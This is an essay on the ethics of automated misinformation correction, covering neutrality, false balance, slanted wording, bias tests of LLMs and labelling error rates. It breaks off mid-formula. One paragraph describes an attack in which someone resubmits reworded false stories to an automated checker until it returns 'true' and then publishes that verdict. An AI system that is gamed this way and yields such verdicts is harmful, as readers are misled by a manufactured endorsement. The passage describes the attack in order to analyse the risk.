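# Ethical risks of automated misinformation correction: neutrality, accuracy and the amplification of viewpoints

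## How automated correction works and whom it affects

Automated correction uses software to judge whether a claim is true and to show readers the result. The software today is usually a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text that generates text in reply to a prompt. A claim is any statement that evidence could support or refute, whether typed, spoken in a video or implied by a photograph. The system gives each claim a verdict of true, false, misleading or not enough evidence. The verdict may appear as a label, a short mark on the post, or as a correction, a text that explains what is wrong or missing in the claim and gives the evidence.

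Each step of automated correction depends on a choice about which reasonable people differ, even though much of the work looks clerical. The system then applies that choice to every post it handles. A rumour about ballots in a Californian landfill shows where these choices arise.

### One rumour, five steps

Early on 25 September 2020, Elijah Schaffer, a reporter for the conservative outlet Blaze TV, posted photographs on Twitter (now X) and wrote that they showed more than 1,000 mail-in ballots in a dumpster in Sonoma County. Later that morning the website Gateway Pundit published the same pictures and said the person who sent them had seen county workers cover the ballots with cardboard. In *Foreign vs Domestic*, Bak-Coleman, Caulfield and colleagues (2020) traced around 90% of the Twitter conversation to Schaffer's post and to retweets by three other prominent accounts, including Donald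 Trump Jr's. The county replied that the pictures showed empty envelopes from the November 2018 election, which it had sent for recycling as the law allows. California was not due to mail its 2020 ballots until 5 October.

*Justice in Misinformation Detection Systems* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2022) divides automated misinformation detection into three stages: choosing claims, finding evidence and reaching a verdict. Automated correction also involves two more steps, writing the correction and displaying it to readers.

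The system has to pick Schaffer's Sonoma post out of everything else published that day, using a criterion researchers call check-worthiness. Neumann and colleagues write the task as $Y_c = f_1(X, X_{meta})$, where $X$ is the content of the claim, $X_{meta}$ is the data around it, such as likes and reposts, and $Y_c$ is the label or score that decides whether checking goes ahead. The post would do well under almost any version of $f_1$, since it concerned an election and spread fast. Designers make a value judgement when they choose what $f_1$ prioritises. One research team trained a classifier to find sentences whose truth would interest the "general public", and the fact-checking site Snopes has said it writes about whatever most readers ask about. Under either rule, a false story that circulates only within one immigrant community may never be checked. Someone must also decide what the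 post claims. Schaffer added "Big if true" and did not spell out an accusation of fraud, so a system that checks only the literal wording would examine a different claim from one that checks the implication.

Next, the software retrieves and ranks evidence. It searches a collection of documents $C$ and returns a ranked list $D_x$ with relevance scores $S_x$, so that $(D_x, S_x) = f_2(X, X_{meta}, C, C_{meta})$. Early that morning, a search would probably have found little besides the rumour itself. Once the county had posted its denial, there were two accounts to rank, one of them from the accused party. Ranking an election office above a partisan website is a judgement about whom to believe, and in this case there were good grounds for it. In an interview with FactCheck.org for *Photos of Recycled Election Materials in California Prompt False Claim* (2020), the county's registrar of voters,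 Deva Marie Proto, gave details that an outsider could check. State law requires the county to keep election materials for 22 months, and that period ended in September 2020 for the November 2018 election. The returned envelopes showed no tears because a machine slices them open. The old envelopes also had red lines that the new ones lacked. A system that ranked publishers only by their standing would have reached the same answer without any of these reasons, and it would also favour an election office that was wrong.

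The verdict step combines the claim with the evidence: $Y_v = f_3(X, X_{meta}, C, C_{meta})$. PolitiFact, a fact-checking organisation, found that the photographs were real but showed materials that were neither ballots nor from 2020, and rated the claim False. In CapRadio's *Can You Handle The Truth?* (2020), however, Proto said the recycled load at the landfill included voter guides, envelopes, test ballots, unused ballots and possibly some voted ballots, all from 2018 and 2019. "False" is still the right verdict on a claim about ballots for the coming election, but it would be wrong for a claim that any ballots at all were recycled.

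A claim about Santa Clara County, also in California, is harder to classify. People there recovered 36 real ballots that had been discarded and handed them to the registrar, who found 31 eligible and counted them. A post blamed Democratic operatives, but PolitiFact found nothing in the registrar's account to support that. The post combined a real event with an unsupported accusation. The designers of a verdict step decide how the system labels such mixed claims and how confident it must be before it returns "false" instead of "not enough evidence". A lower confidence threshold catches more false claims but also mislabels more accurate ones.

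The writer, human or machine, then chooses the wording. A correction could call Schaffer's post an old photo, a false claim or disinformation, and only the last suggests that Schaffer meant to deceive. The writer also chooses which facts to include in the limited space. A correction that gave the date of the envelopes but ignored the story about the cardboard would have left the workers under suspicion. One that said no ballots had gone to the landfill would have introduced a new error.

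How a correction is displayed determines who sees it and how it affects the post's author. Facebook's published policy in 2020 was to add warnings to posts that fact-checkers had rated false, show those posts to fewer people and remove misinformation that might contribute to imminent harm. Twitter removed Schaffer's post. The county's own tweet had no such platform support, and The Washington Times (2020) reported that it reached fewer users than the conservative accounts that had shared the pictures. Placing a correction directly under a post shows it to the rumour's own audience but does some damage to the author's standing, and the operator has to decide how much damage is fair.

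### Labels, replies and notes

Platforms, chatbots and automated note writers carry out these steps differently. The oldest form is the label that a platform's classifier applies. Facebook reportedly labelled 180 million messages as potentially misleading during the 2020 election season, and Twitter said it labelled 300,000. Facebook's software also matched new posts against claims that people had already checked, so one human verdict could cover many copies.

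Chatbots check claims when users ask them to. On X, for example, a user can tag Grok, the platform's built-in chatbot, beneath a post and ask whether the post is true, and Grok replies publicly. X also has AI note writers, which are automated accounts that propose notes for Community Notes, a programme in which contributors write notes on posts and rate one another's notes. A proposed note becomes visible to all users only when people who usually disagree rate it helpful.

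People control different steps in each form of automated correction. A user who tags Grok selects the claim, but nobody has to approve the reply before it appears. An AI note writer drafts the note, and human raters determine whether it appears. A labelling classifier can carry out every step, from selecting the claim to displaying the label, using only the company's settings.

Professional fact-checkers follow much the same sequence more slowly, and under their own names. A post of 13 June 2026 claimed that 675 ballots for Spencer Pratt, a former candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had turned up in a dumpster in "San Recto". Payne (2026), in *675 Ballots For Spencer Pratt Were NOT Found In Dumpster*, looked for the town on Google Maps and found that it did not exist. Payne then searched two news services for reports of the incident and wrote to the county election office, whose denial arrived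 on 15 June. The published article shows these steps, so readers can repeat the searches. Writing to the election office also produced new evidence, which a retrieval system cannot do if it only searches existing documents. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, credits the profession's international network with building shared methods and standards, and notes that most current uses of AI in fact-checking are hybrids in which people still take part.

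In 2016 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, began a programme in which independent fact-checkers reviewed and rated posts, according to Lacourt's *Meta terminates its fact-checking programme* (2025). FactCheck.org and PolitiFact were both partners when they examined the Sonoma rumour. Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that it would end the programme in the United States. Xinhua's *Meta to officially abandon fact-checking program in U.S* (2025) quoted Joel Kaplan, the company's head of global affairs, on the closing date, 7 April. Meta replaced the programme with a version of Community Notes that, in Kaplan's words, had "no penalties attached".

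The midterm elections of November 2026 were the first nationwide US vote under the new arrangement. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians*, collected 6,519 notes that appeared on Meta's platforms in the month before the vote. About a quarter concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta had previously barred its fact-checkers from flagging, but many offered opinion or needless context instead of checking a claim. Meta reported an average of 240 published notes a day, which is few for three platforms of that size. This average is not directly comparable with the 180 million figure, which counts labelled messages.

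### Four parties with a claim to fair treatment

Debates about moderation usually concern the post's author and free speech, which Neumann and colleagues argue leaves out most of the people involved. A hiring algorithm's decision mainly affects the applicant, but a decision about a post affects its author, its audience and often a person or group it discusses. In work on informational justice, the information scholar Kay Mathiesen had already described what justice requires for each of them. Neumann and colleagues add the people who supply the evidence, because a checking system has to assess their claims too.

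| Party | What fairness requires | In the Sonoma case | The error that wrongs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of claims | Participation: a chance to communicate on the same terms as others | Schaffer, Gateway Pundit, everyone who reposted | An accurate post labelled false |
| People the claim is about | Recognition: fair and accurate representation | The workers said to have hidden ballots; the election office | A false accusation left without a label |
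| Readers | Distribution: a fair share of good information | Voters deciding whether to trust mail-in voting | A falsehood that passes, or accurate information that the platform hides |
| Sources of evidence | Epistemic justice: the credibility that their knowledge merits | The registrar; users who reported the post; the person who sent the photographs | Reliable testimony ranked low or ignored |

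The person who sent the photographs claimed to have witnessed a cover-up, and nearly everyone who checked the story discounted the account. Neumann and colleagues, following the philosopher Miranda Fricker, use "epistemic injustice" to mean an *unfair* deficit of credibility. This deficit had a sound basis, because the ballots supposedly under the cardboard had not yet gone out to voters. If a system had discounted the same person for having few followers, or for appearing on a website that search engines rank low, that person could have fairly complained of epistemic injustice even though the verdict was correct.

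A change in correction policy can help one group and hurt another, even within the same political camp. Neumann and colleagues cite reporting that Facebook, facing complaints of bias against conservatives, changed some of its standards so that content it would once have flagged went unlabelled. This benefited conservative authors but left conservative readers, who were the most likely to see those posts, less protected against falsehoods. A platform that judged fairness only by authors' complaints would count the change as an improvement.

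Neumann and colleagues also propose ways to measure such harms. For missed claims, they propose checking whether the system overlooks check-worthy claims at the same rate for every group. The comparison has to cover the whole sequence, because errors add up from one step to the next. In a hypothetical system, the selection step catches 80% of the false claims about one group and 60% of those about another, and the verdict step then recognises the same proportions of the claims it receives. If the errors at the two steps are independent, the system correctly labels 64% of false claims about the first group and 36% about the second, a gap of 28 percentage points, compared with 20 at each step.

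The framework classifies complaints but does not rank them. Under it, the Sonoma workers, Schaffer and the voters each have a recognised interest, but it does not specify how many wrongly labelled authors a platform should accept to spare readers a given amount of falsehood.

### The case for automating

Sonoma County responded quickly, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues judge that this limited others' opportunity to amplify the story. Even so, the Gateway Pundit article drew more than 7,500 interactions on Facebook in its first day. FactCheck.org interviewed the registrar on 28 September, three days after the first post. Yajima, Oka and Okubo (2026) point out in *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* that professional organisations also have to focus on posts that spread widely or seem likely to do serious damage. Readers therefore cannot look up a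 verdict on most of the posts in their feeds.

Rumours also return. In June 2026 the Sonoma photograph circulated again, this time as supposed proof that someone had thrown away envelopes from California's primary election. MEAWW's *Does the viral image show California primary election envelopes discarded* (2026) reports that the registrar's office had to repeat the explanation it had given nearly six years earlier. The case for automation is strongest with recurring rumours like this one, because software can match an old image to an existing fact-check in moments and the evidence is already public.

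Delays in correcting false claims do damage on election days, because a correction published the next morning is too late for a voter who believed the claim and stayed at home. AP's *False accusations and unverified claims quickly spread about Election Day voting* (2026) describes how a programming fault stopped ballot scanners in Westchester County, New York, on 3 November 2026. Posts blamed Democratic cheating, although the Republican congressman defending his seat said there were "no shenanigans".

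Leaving such claims uncorrected therefore also harms people, including the officials whom a rumour accuses and, in the worst cases, people in physical danger. Neumann and colleagues cite rumours on WhatsApp that led a mob to murder the people named in them. An automated corrector that makes mistakes should be compared with what readers would otherwise have, which for most posts is no check at all.

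One weakness of the argument from speed is that a correction would do most good in the first hours of a rumour, when there is the least evidence to retrieve. A system that answers instantly and without limit is also open to a kind of abuse that newsrooms hardly face. Yajima and colleagues describe someone who repeatedly submits a false story to an automated checker, changing the text slightly each time, until the checker returns "true", and who then publishes that verdict as an endorsement. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one "true" verdict, and readers would see only that one.

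## What neutrality can mean for a correction

Someone who calls a correction biased may be objecting to its purpose, the rules behind it, the harm it does to one side, or its phrasing. Any one of these objections can be valid when the others are not, so to respond, an operator has to know which kind of neutrality the critic means.

### Four senses of neutrality

Political philosophers drew most of the distinctions between kinds of neutrality while arguing about governments. Liberal neutrality is the idea that a state should not favour one view of the good life over others. Patten (2012) distinguishes several versions of it in *Liberal Neutrality*.

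Neutrality of aim concerns intentions. A state breaches it by adopting a policy in order to make one way of life more or less successful, and the operator of a corrector breaches it by setting out to help or hurt a party. A policy can meet this standard and still favour one side. Patten imagines legislators who have no opinion on whether the majority's religion is true, but who make it the official religion because they expect this to strengthen the state's authority. Their policy plainly favours the religion, although they do not aim to promote it for its own sake. Similarly, an operator who only wants to clear the queue might check only the opposition's claims because those attract the most complaints.

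Procedural neutrality means applying the same rules and standards of evidence to every claim, whoever makes it. It resembles what Patten calls neutrality of treatment, which depends on what the state gives each group, regardless of how the group fares afterwards. In one of Patten's examples, a local authority opens a field to any team that signs up. Softball is popular and cricket is not, so the few cricketers never find enough players for a game, but the authority has treated both groups alike. In another, a state taxes goods used by one group at 15% and goods used by a rival group at 25%, which is unequal treatment even if nobody changes their habits. Similarly, a corrector that requires two sources to accept one party's claims but only one to accept the other's treats the parties unequally, even when the extra source would not change any verdict.

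Neutrality of effect means that corrections leave no side better or worse off. The philosopher Joseph Raz, a leading critic of liberal neutrality, defined it roughly this way in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa, 2010) explains that Raz's neutral party helps or hinders each side equally, and acts as it does because the effect is equal. Raz calls an accidentally equal effect by-product neutrality. A corrector that labelled posts at random could be neutral in this sense if it happened to harm each side equally. Patten objects that almost no policy is neutral in its effects. Even basic liberties make it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep their followers, and liberals do not think they owe those ways of life compensation.

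A correction is neutrally worded when its phrasing, emphasis and choice of facts do not favour a side beyond what the evidence supports. For example, "The photograph dates from 2018" is neutrally worded even though it may embarrass the person who posted the photograph, because the embarrassment comes from the date rather than the wording.

Accuracy, meaning whether the verdict fits the facts, is separate from all these kinds of neutrality. A system that labelled every post false would treat all authors alike but would often be wrong. A party activist who published only true corrections of the other party's mistakes would be accurate but not neutral in aim or procedure. Balance is also distinct from accuracy and neutrality. It concerns how much space or weight each position receives, and equal weight is appropriate only when the evidence is about equal.

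The analogy with the state is limited because a government can decline to rank ways of life without considering any of them false, while a corrector has to determine which claims are false. It therefore cannot be neutral between true and false claims, though it can still be neutral between the people who make them.

### A rumour that only one party likes

Conservative accounts spread the Sonoma ballot rumour, so correcting it hurts only one side. Suppose the operator did not want to hurt conservatives, would have run the same checks on a rumour about Republican officials, and wrote only that the photographs showed old envelopes from the 2018 election. The correction is then neutral in aim, procedure and wording, and any complaint has to be about its effect.

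Even that complaint depends on which baseline is used. Conservatives lose some credibility compared with a world in which nobody answers the rumour, but if the baseline is a world in which nobody posted it, the correction takes away an advantage they should never have had. According to Iwasa, Raz held that there are always several baselines, that they lead to conflicting answers and that there is no rational ground for preferring one. A corrector does have a reason to prefer the second, since no party has a fair claim to benefit from a falsehood, but that reason comes from the value of accuracy and not from neutrality.

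An operator who insisted on equal effects would have to tolerate errors. If supporters of one party post 100 false claims in a week, supporters of the other post 40, and the corrector catches 80% of each, it labels 80 posts on one side and 32 on the other. To equalise the totals without mislabelling anything, it could label at most 40 posts on each side, leaving at least 60 of the first party's false claims uncorrected. That party's own followers would see most of them. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, a position paper by Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), makes the general point that the quality of information may differ between political viewpoints, so a system that pursues neutrality may have to let in worse information.

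### The origin of COVID-19

Here the evidence itself was incomplete. On 8 February 2021 Facebook added the claim that COVID-19 is "man-made or manufactured" to the list of falsehoods it would remove. The company's head of integrity, Rosen (2020), explained the policy in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, a post that Facebook kept updating. According to the post, the company had consulted health organisations, including the World Health Organization, and regarded the listed claims as debunked. Pages and groups that repeatedly shared them risked being removed themselves. On 26 May Facebook stopped removing the claim, citing "ongoing investigations" into the origin of the disease.

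Nothing in these announcements points to a partisan aim, but that is weak evidence because, as Fisher and colleagues observe, outsiders can never fully establish what a decision-maker intended. The procedure is easier to fault. Facebook gave the same verdict and penalty to two claims on its list, although the evidence against them was very different. Researchers had repeatedly tested the claim that vaccines cause autism and found no support for it, while the origin of the virus was still under investigation. A verdict of "not enough evidence" would have suited the claim about the virus's origin better.

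The wording of Facebook's rule also mattered, because it covered claims that the virus was manufactured, which are narrower than claims that it came from a laboratory. If a researcher had caught a natural virus from a sample, the pandemic would have started in a laboratory although nobody had made the virus. Summaries easily lose this distinction. *Facebook will no longer remove claims that COVID-19 is man-made* (Morris, 2021), published in Fortune, described a ban on claims that the cause of the pandemic was "created in a lab", which a hurried reader could take to include an accidental leak. Software that matches posts to banned claims by similarity could make the same mistake thousands of times.

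The rule affected people who suspected a laboratory origin, and official opinion later moved towards them. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a leak as the true origin of the pandemic. In *Animal spillover?*, Carlson (2026) reported for NPR in July that the argument had been revived by the release of the pandemic diaries of Anthony Fauci, formerly the US government's chief infectious-disease scientist. A corrector that ranked sources by official standing could have called the laboratory claim false in early 2021 and true in 2025 merely because a different authority had spoken. Procedural neutrality requires it to judge an engineered virus, an accidental leak and a spillover from animals separately, and to change each verdict only when the evidence changes.

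### Is a neutral corrector impossible?

Three premises lead to the conclusion that no corrector can be neutral:

1. Every step of automated correction requires a choice that the evidence alone does not settle.
2. Each such choice leaves someone better or worse off than another available choice would have done.
3. A corrector that leaves someone better or worse off through a choice of this kind is not neutral.

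The Sonoma rumour is good evidence for the first premise, since people had to decide what was worth checking, whom to believe and how confident to be. Fisher and colleagues add two technical reasons. An LLM absorbs biases from its training data and from the people who rate its answers. Its outputs also vary by chance, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased reply.

The second premise holds even for a corrector that stays silent. Iwasa retells a case from the philosopher Alan Montefiore in which two children quarrel and each asks their father for support. The older, stronger child wins whether the father refuses to intervene or gives both the same help. Raz used the case to show that neutral conduct can be unfair. A platform that had left the Sonoma rumour alone would have been in the father's position, with prominent accounts on one side and a county office with a much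 smaller audience on the other.

The third premise is the weak one because it assumes that neutrality means neutrality of effect. Someone who means procedural neutrality can accept the first two premises and reject the conclusion, just as Patten calls the sports field neutral while expecting it to disadvantage the cricketers.

A critic can reply that the choice of procedure is partisan. Iwasa quotes the legal scholar Michael Perry, who argued that there is no neutral justification for neutral politics, because anyone who defends it must defend some view of what politics is for. Similarly, a corrector that gives more weight to published records than to personal testimony favours people who already trust official records.

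Patten answers that neutrality can rest on values that are not neutral. The United States might stay out of a dispute between Denmark and Norway to keep Sweden's friendship, and it would still be neutral between the two. Similarly, an operator can apply one standard to every party because it holds the partisan-sounding view that people should be able to find out what is true. Patten also accepts that neutrality founded in this way has limits. The state does not owe it to ways of life that reject its founding value, and other values can outweigh it. By the same reasoning, a publisher who fabricates documents cannot complain that a rule against fabrication puts fabricators at a disadvantage.

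This answer shows that procedural neutrality is a coherent goal, but not how close any real system comes to it. Fisher and colleagues argue that developers should aim to approximate neutrality, and they draw support from Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Iwasa, however, reads Raz as denying that a state can even approximate neutrality. The two readings are compatible if degrees of neutrality make sense only relative to a baseline. An operator that has chosen a baseline, such as equal standards of evidence, can measure how far its system departs from it, but critics who prefer another baseline will get a different measurement.

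Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for AI systems in general. Several that suit a chatbot answering questions of opinion would work poorly in a system that corrects misinformation.

| Technique | What the system does | What it would cost in a correction |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | The false claim stands |
| Avoidance | Offers related facts without answering | Readers must guess the verdict |
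| Reasonable pluralism | Presents every reasonable viewpoint | A false claim may pass for a reasonable view |
| Output transparency | Marks its own answer as slanted | The slanted text still influences readers |
| Uniform neutrality | Responds alike whatever the user's identity or the topic's politics | Every answer may share the same error |
| Reflective neutrality | Mirrors each user's own leaning | Two readers get different verdicts on one claim |
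| System transparency | Publishes the system's known leanings | Readers who know of a bias can still absorb it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Relies on many systems with different leanings | Readers meet contradictory verdicts |

Uniform neutrality comes closest to procedural neutrality, and system transparency lets outsiders check whether an operator has achieved it. Reflective neutrality may be harmless when someone wants help choosing a candidate, but it would defeat the purpose of a corrector, because whether the Sonoma envelopes were from 2018 does not depend on who is asking.

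### False balance

An operator who fears accusations of bias can overcorrect into false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. A note on the Sonoma photographs would be falsely balanced if it stated that some people saw discarded ballots while election officials disputed this. Both halves of the sentence are true, but a reader would still think the matter was open.

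A compromise between two positions is no more neutral than choosing one of them. In Iwasa's example, two people want a public good in amounts of −4 and 6, so a state that supplies 1 is equally far from both. If a third person arrives who wants exactly 1, the same policy favours that person. A corrector that settled halfway between "massive fraud" and "no fraud" would likewise endorse those who believe in moderate fraud. Iwasa adds that the state could treat the three more equally by supplying 1,000, which is 1,004, 994 and 999 away from the amounts they want, almost the same in proportion. But nobody wants that amount, and a corrector that avoids every verdict has a similar fault.

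Models can hedge even when a direct answer is appropriate. Fisher and colleagues turned articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights into questions and judged that each deserved a direct answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its replies and avoided the question in another 16.7%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, from the same year, answered 64.6% of the questions directly. The researchers chose the desired responses themselves and call those choices subjective. The questions also concerned rights, which are not factual claims like the date of a photograph. Still, the result suggests that a habit of presenting all sides can extend beyond the topics where it is appropriate.

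How a user phrases the question also matters. In the same tests, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 82.4% of its replies to good-faith questions about conspiracy theories, which Fisher and colleagues consider a strength. Presenting several viewpoints is reasonable when a user asks for the arguments for and against a theory. But someone reading a note beneath a post needs to know whether the post is right, and a list of arguments on each side would not tell them.

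A timid corrector can also create false balance by treating a settled question as open. "Not enough evidence" was a fair description of the laboratory-leak claim in 2021, though Facebook treated the question as settled. Giving the same verdict on the Sonoma ballots after the registrar's explanation would have wronged the county's workers to appear impartial.

### How true sentences can slant

An LLM writes each correction afresh, so slant can enter through its phrasing even when the verdict is right. Imagine that a councillor named Reyes posts that the county sent 1,200 voters the wrong ballot and did nothing about it. The county did send the wrong ballots. It mailed replacements to everyone affected a week later, and an inquiry into the cause has not finished. One possible correction reads:

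> No evidence has emerged that anyone tampered with ballots. The county mailed a replacement to every affected voter. Reyes, who is seeking re-election, has seized on the mix-up to attack election staff.

A neutral correction from the same facts might read:

> The county sent 1,200 voters the wrong ballot, as Reyes wrote. It mailed replacements to all of them a week later, so the statement that it did nothing is wrong. An inquiry into the cause is still under way.

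Every factual statement in the slanted version is true. But it opens by rebutting an accusation of tampering that Reyes never made, which makes the post look wilder than it was. "No evidence has emerged" sounds like the result of a finished investigation, although the investigation is still going on. The text leaves out the number of voters, the week's delay and that the main part of the post was right. The words "seized on" and "attack" suggest a motive. A writer could just as easily slant the correction against the county by dwelling on the 1,200 voters and calling the replacements belated.

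Loaded words are the easiest of these faults to find, since software can search for them. Omission is harder to detect, because doing so requires information that the text leaves out. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models detect omission in news previews, the headline and picture that social media users see before they click. Its benchmark contains 6,000 previews of real articles, half of them misleading. The researchers had LLMs describe what a reader would conclude from the preview alone and then from the full article, and counted the preview as misleading if the two impressions differed substantially. They kept only previews on which two models agreed, and human annotators confirmed more than 94% of the labels they checked.

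On the 1,000 test previews, the most accurate model without special training caught 76% of the misleading ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the fair ones. A much smaller model from the same family caught 42%. A version of the small model that reasons step by step before answering caught 71% but wrongly flagged 32% of the fair previews. After Li and colleagues trained the small model to compare the two impressions, it caught 88% and wrongly flagged 16%.

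These previews are general news, not political corrections, but a correction is also a short text that stands in for longer evidence. Missing background caused most of the misleading previews, and a complete change of frame caused fewer. Li and colleagues limited their rewritten headlines to three extra words, which suggests that some omissions can be repaired with a few words. An operator could run the same comparison on its draft corrections to check whether each one leaves the impression that the retrieved documents support.

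### The swap test

A single correction is hard to judge for slant because the reader has to imagine what a fair one would look like. The swap test provides a second correction for comparison. The tester changes only the party named in a claim and runs the corrector on both versions. If the post about Reyes's party receives the slanted note and the matching post about a rival party receives the neutral one, the difference is evidence of bias, whatever the corrector's designers intended.

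The closest idea in Fisher and colleagues' list is uniform neutrality, which they write as $M(x|K) \approx M(x|L)$. Here $M$ is the system, $x$ is the input, and $K$ and $L$ are two sets of surrounding details, such as the user's location. Someone who asks where to register to vote should get an equally useful answer in a conservative state and a liberal one. Fisher and colleagues extend the idea to topics, suggesting that a system should express similar sentiments when asked how it feels about Donald Trump and about Barack Obama.

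Swapping Trump for Obama can make the test misleading because the two have different records. A claim that is true of one may be false of the other, and an accurate corrector *should* then return different verdicts. Testers can avoid this problem by inventing both politicians, or by giving the corrector a fixed set of documents in which only the names change. However, a test with invented names may miss a model's bias toward or against real people who appear in its training data.

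Chance is a further difficulty. Suppose a corrector returns "false" in 70 of 100 runs when a claim names one party and in 60 of 100 when it names the other. If the runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100} + \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.067.$$

The gap of 10 percentage points is about 1.5 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 400 runs of each version, the same gap would be about three standard errors and much harder to attribute to chance. Even then, the result would apply to only one claim, so a tester needs to try many claims on many topics before drawing conclusions about the system.

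A corrector can also pass the test and still be poor. One that labels every claim false treats the parties identically. One that never selects claims about a favoured party for checking may score perfectly when the tester supplies the pairs of claims. The test detects unequal handling only of the claims it uses, so it can support a charge of bias more firmly than it can rule bias out.

### What happens when an LLM rewrites partisan news

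If slant lies partly in wording, an LLM might be able to remove it. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested this on opinion headlines from MSNBC, a left-leaning US news channel. They asked 121 conservatives how trustworthy they found 20 recent headlines with their subheadings, then had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the ten with the lowest ratings.

In the first experiment, the model could only replace charged words with milder ones. "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act" became a "criticism" of it, and a "license" to discriminate became a "permission". Each of 176 conservative participants read all ten headlines, each randomly shown in its original or rewritten form. The milder words made no detectable difference. Trust rose by 0.05 points on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.17), and readers did not find the headlines less biased. A separate group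 who saw both versions side by side rated the rewritten ones slightly less biased, at 59.4 against 63.1 out of 100. The null result is more relevant because people scrolling past a correction see only one version.

In the second experiment, Feroz and Kunst let the model restructure whole sentences. The Civil Rights Act headline now described Trump's "recent stance", which was "viewed as permitting discrimination". The rewritten headlines raised trust by 0.27 points among 348 participants (176 conservatives and 172 liberals). Trust rose by 0.37 points among conservatives and 0.16 among liberals, so the channel did not lose the trust of its usual audience. Willingness to consider the article's perspective rose by 0.19 points overall.

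These gains are small, and they are not evidence that the new wording was more neutral. The prompt asked the model to move towards one camp by aligning the text with "a conservative communication style". It also told the model to preserve all facts, but when 88 conservative raters compared the rewritten versions with the originals, they judged that factual claims had changed in 38.1% of comparisons, against 24.0% for the word swaps. The Civil Rights Act example shows how this can happen. The original subheading stated that the White House wanted to make discrimination in hiring easier. The rewritten one gave the aim as simplifying hiring regulations, which appeared nowhere in the original headline or subheading, and mentioned discrimination only as something the change could permit.

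In opinion journalism, "viewed as" may be a fair way to mark a contested judgement, but in a correction it can create false balance. "The envelopes are viewed as being from 2018" would please more readers than a flat statement but give them less information. The experiments also did not include liberals reading rewritten headlines from a conservative channel, so they cannot show whether the method works equally well in both directions.

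Feroz and Kunst also tested whether models can predict how readers will react. They gave six OpenAI models the profiles of the human participants and had them answer the same questions. All six predicted that the word swaps would reduce perceived bias and increase trust, but the human participants showed neither effect. In the second experiment, three of the models also predicted a backlash among liberals that did not occur. An operator who relied on simulated readers to approve the wording of its corrections would have misjudged both the benefits and the risks of these swaps.

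### Official and company definitions

Governments and AI companies have begun to write their own definitions of neutrality. On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the LLMs that US federal agencies buy. Its "truth-seeking" principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second principle, "ideological neutrality", requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into their outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office instructed agencies to write both principles into their contracts.

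Because it includes the word "intentionally", the second principle mainly concerns developers' aims, and neutrality of aim is the hardest kind to verify. A developer whose model slants by accident could comply. The principle's only named example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so developers can tell more clearly what to avoid on one side than on the other. The truth-seeking principle is more useful for a corrector, and following it can lead a model to disagree with the government. For example, a model that acknowledged uncertainty about the origin of COVID-19 would contradict the White House's page on the subject.

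OpenAI's definition focuses on wording. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes the company's test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics, phrased from liberal, neutral and conservative standpoints. Another LLM graded the answers for five faults: presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, and declining to answer without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies in actual use showed signs of political bias. Since that figure covers all replies, most of which have nothing to do with politics, it is a poor measure of how often political answers are slanted.

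Anthropic uses a form of the swap test. In *Measuring political bias in Claude*, from November 2025, it gave several models 1,350 pairs of prompts. Each pair requested the same kind of help from opposing political standpoints, and an LLM graded whether the model answered both prompts with equal thoroughness and willingness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for xAI's Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Developers have since replaced these models, so the scores illustrate the method better than they describe current systems.

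Both companies use an LLM as the judge. Feroz and Kunst's simulated readers are a reason for caution, although grading a text against written criteria is a different task from predicting how people will react to it. The larger obstacle to using either test on a corrector is that both reward equal treatment of opposing requests. A chatbot that writes equally good essays for and against a tax cut serves both users well. But if one user asks a corrector for proof that the Sonoma ballots were real and another asks for proof that they were not, the corrector should not give the first user what they asked for.

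## Wrong labels and their effect on readers

A corrector can produce false positives, where it labels an accurate claim false or misleading, and false negatives, where it passes a false claim as true or leaves it unlabelled. The Californian ballot stories could lead to both errors. Someone who correctly posted that people in Santa Clara County had found real ballots thrown away might get a "false" label because the wording resembled the Sonoma rumour. The Sonoma rumour might go unlabelled because the county had not yet replied to it.

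False positives mainly harm people whose posts are wrongly labelled, who usually notice the label and can object. False negatives harm the people a rumour accuses, who may never see it, and readers who believe it and so have no reason to complain. An operator that relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about false positives, even if its system produces more false negatives.

### When most labels are wrong

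Suppose a platform checks 10,000 posts, of which 200 are false, with a system that correctly classifies 95% of the false posts and 95% of the accurate ones. The system labels 190 of the false posts as false, but it also labels 490 of the 9,800 accurate posts as false. About 72% of its 680 labels are therefore wrong.

This happens because accurate posts outnumber false ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more labels than a high success rate among the false ones. If $p$ is the share of posts that are false, $s$ the share of false posts the system catches and $f$ the share of accurate posts it wrongly labels, the share of labels that are wrong is

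$$\frac{(1-p)f}{ps+(1-p)f}.$$

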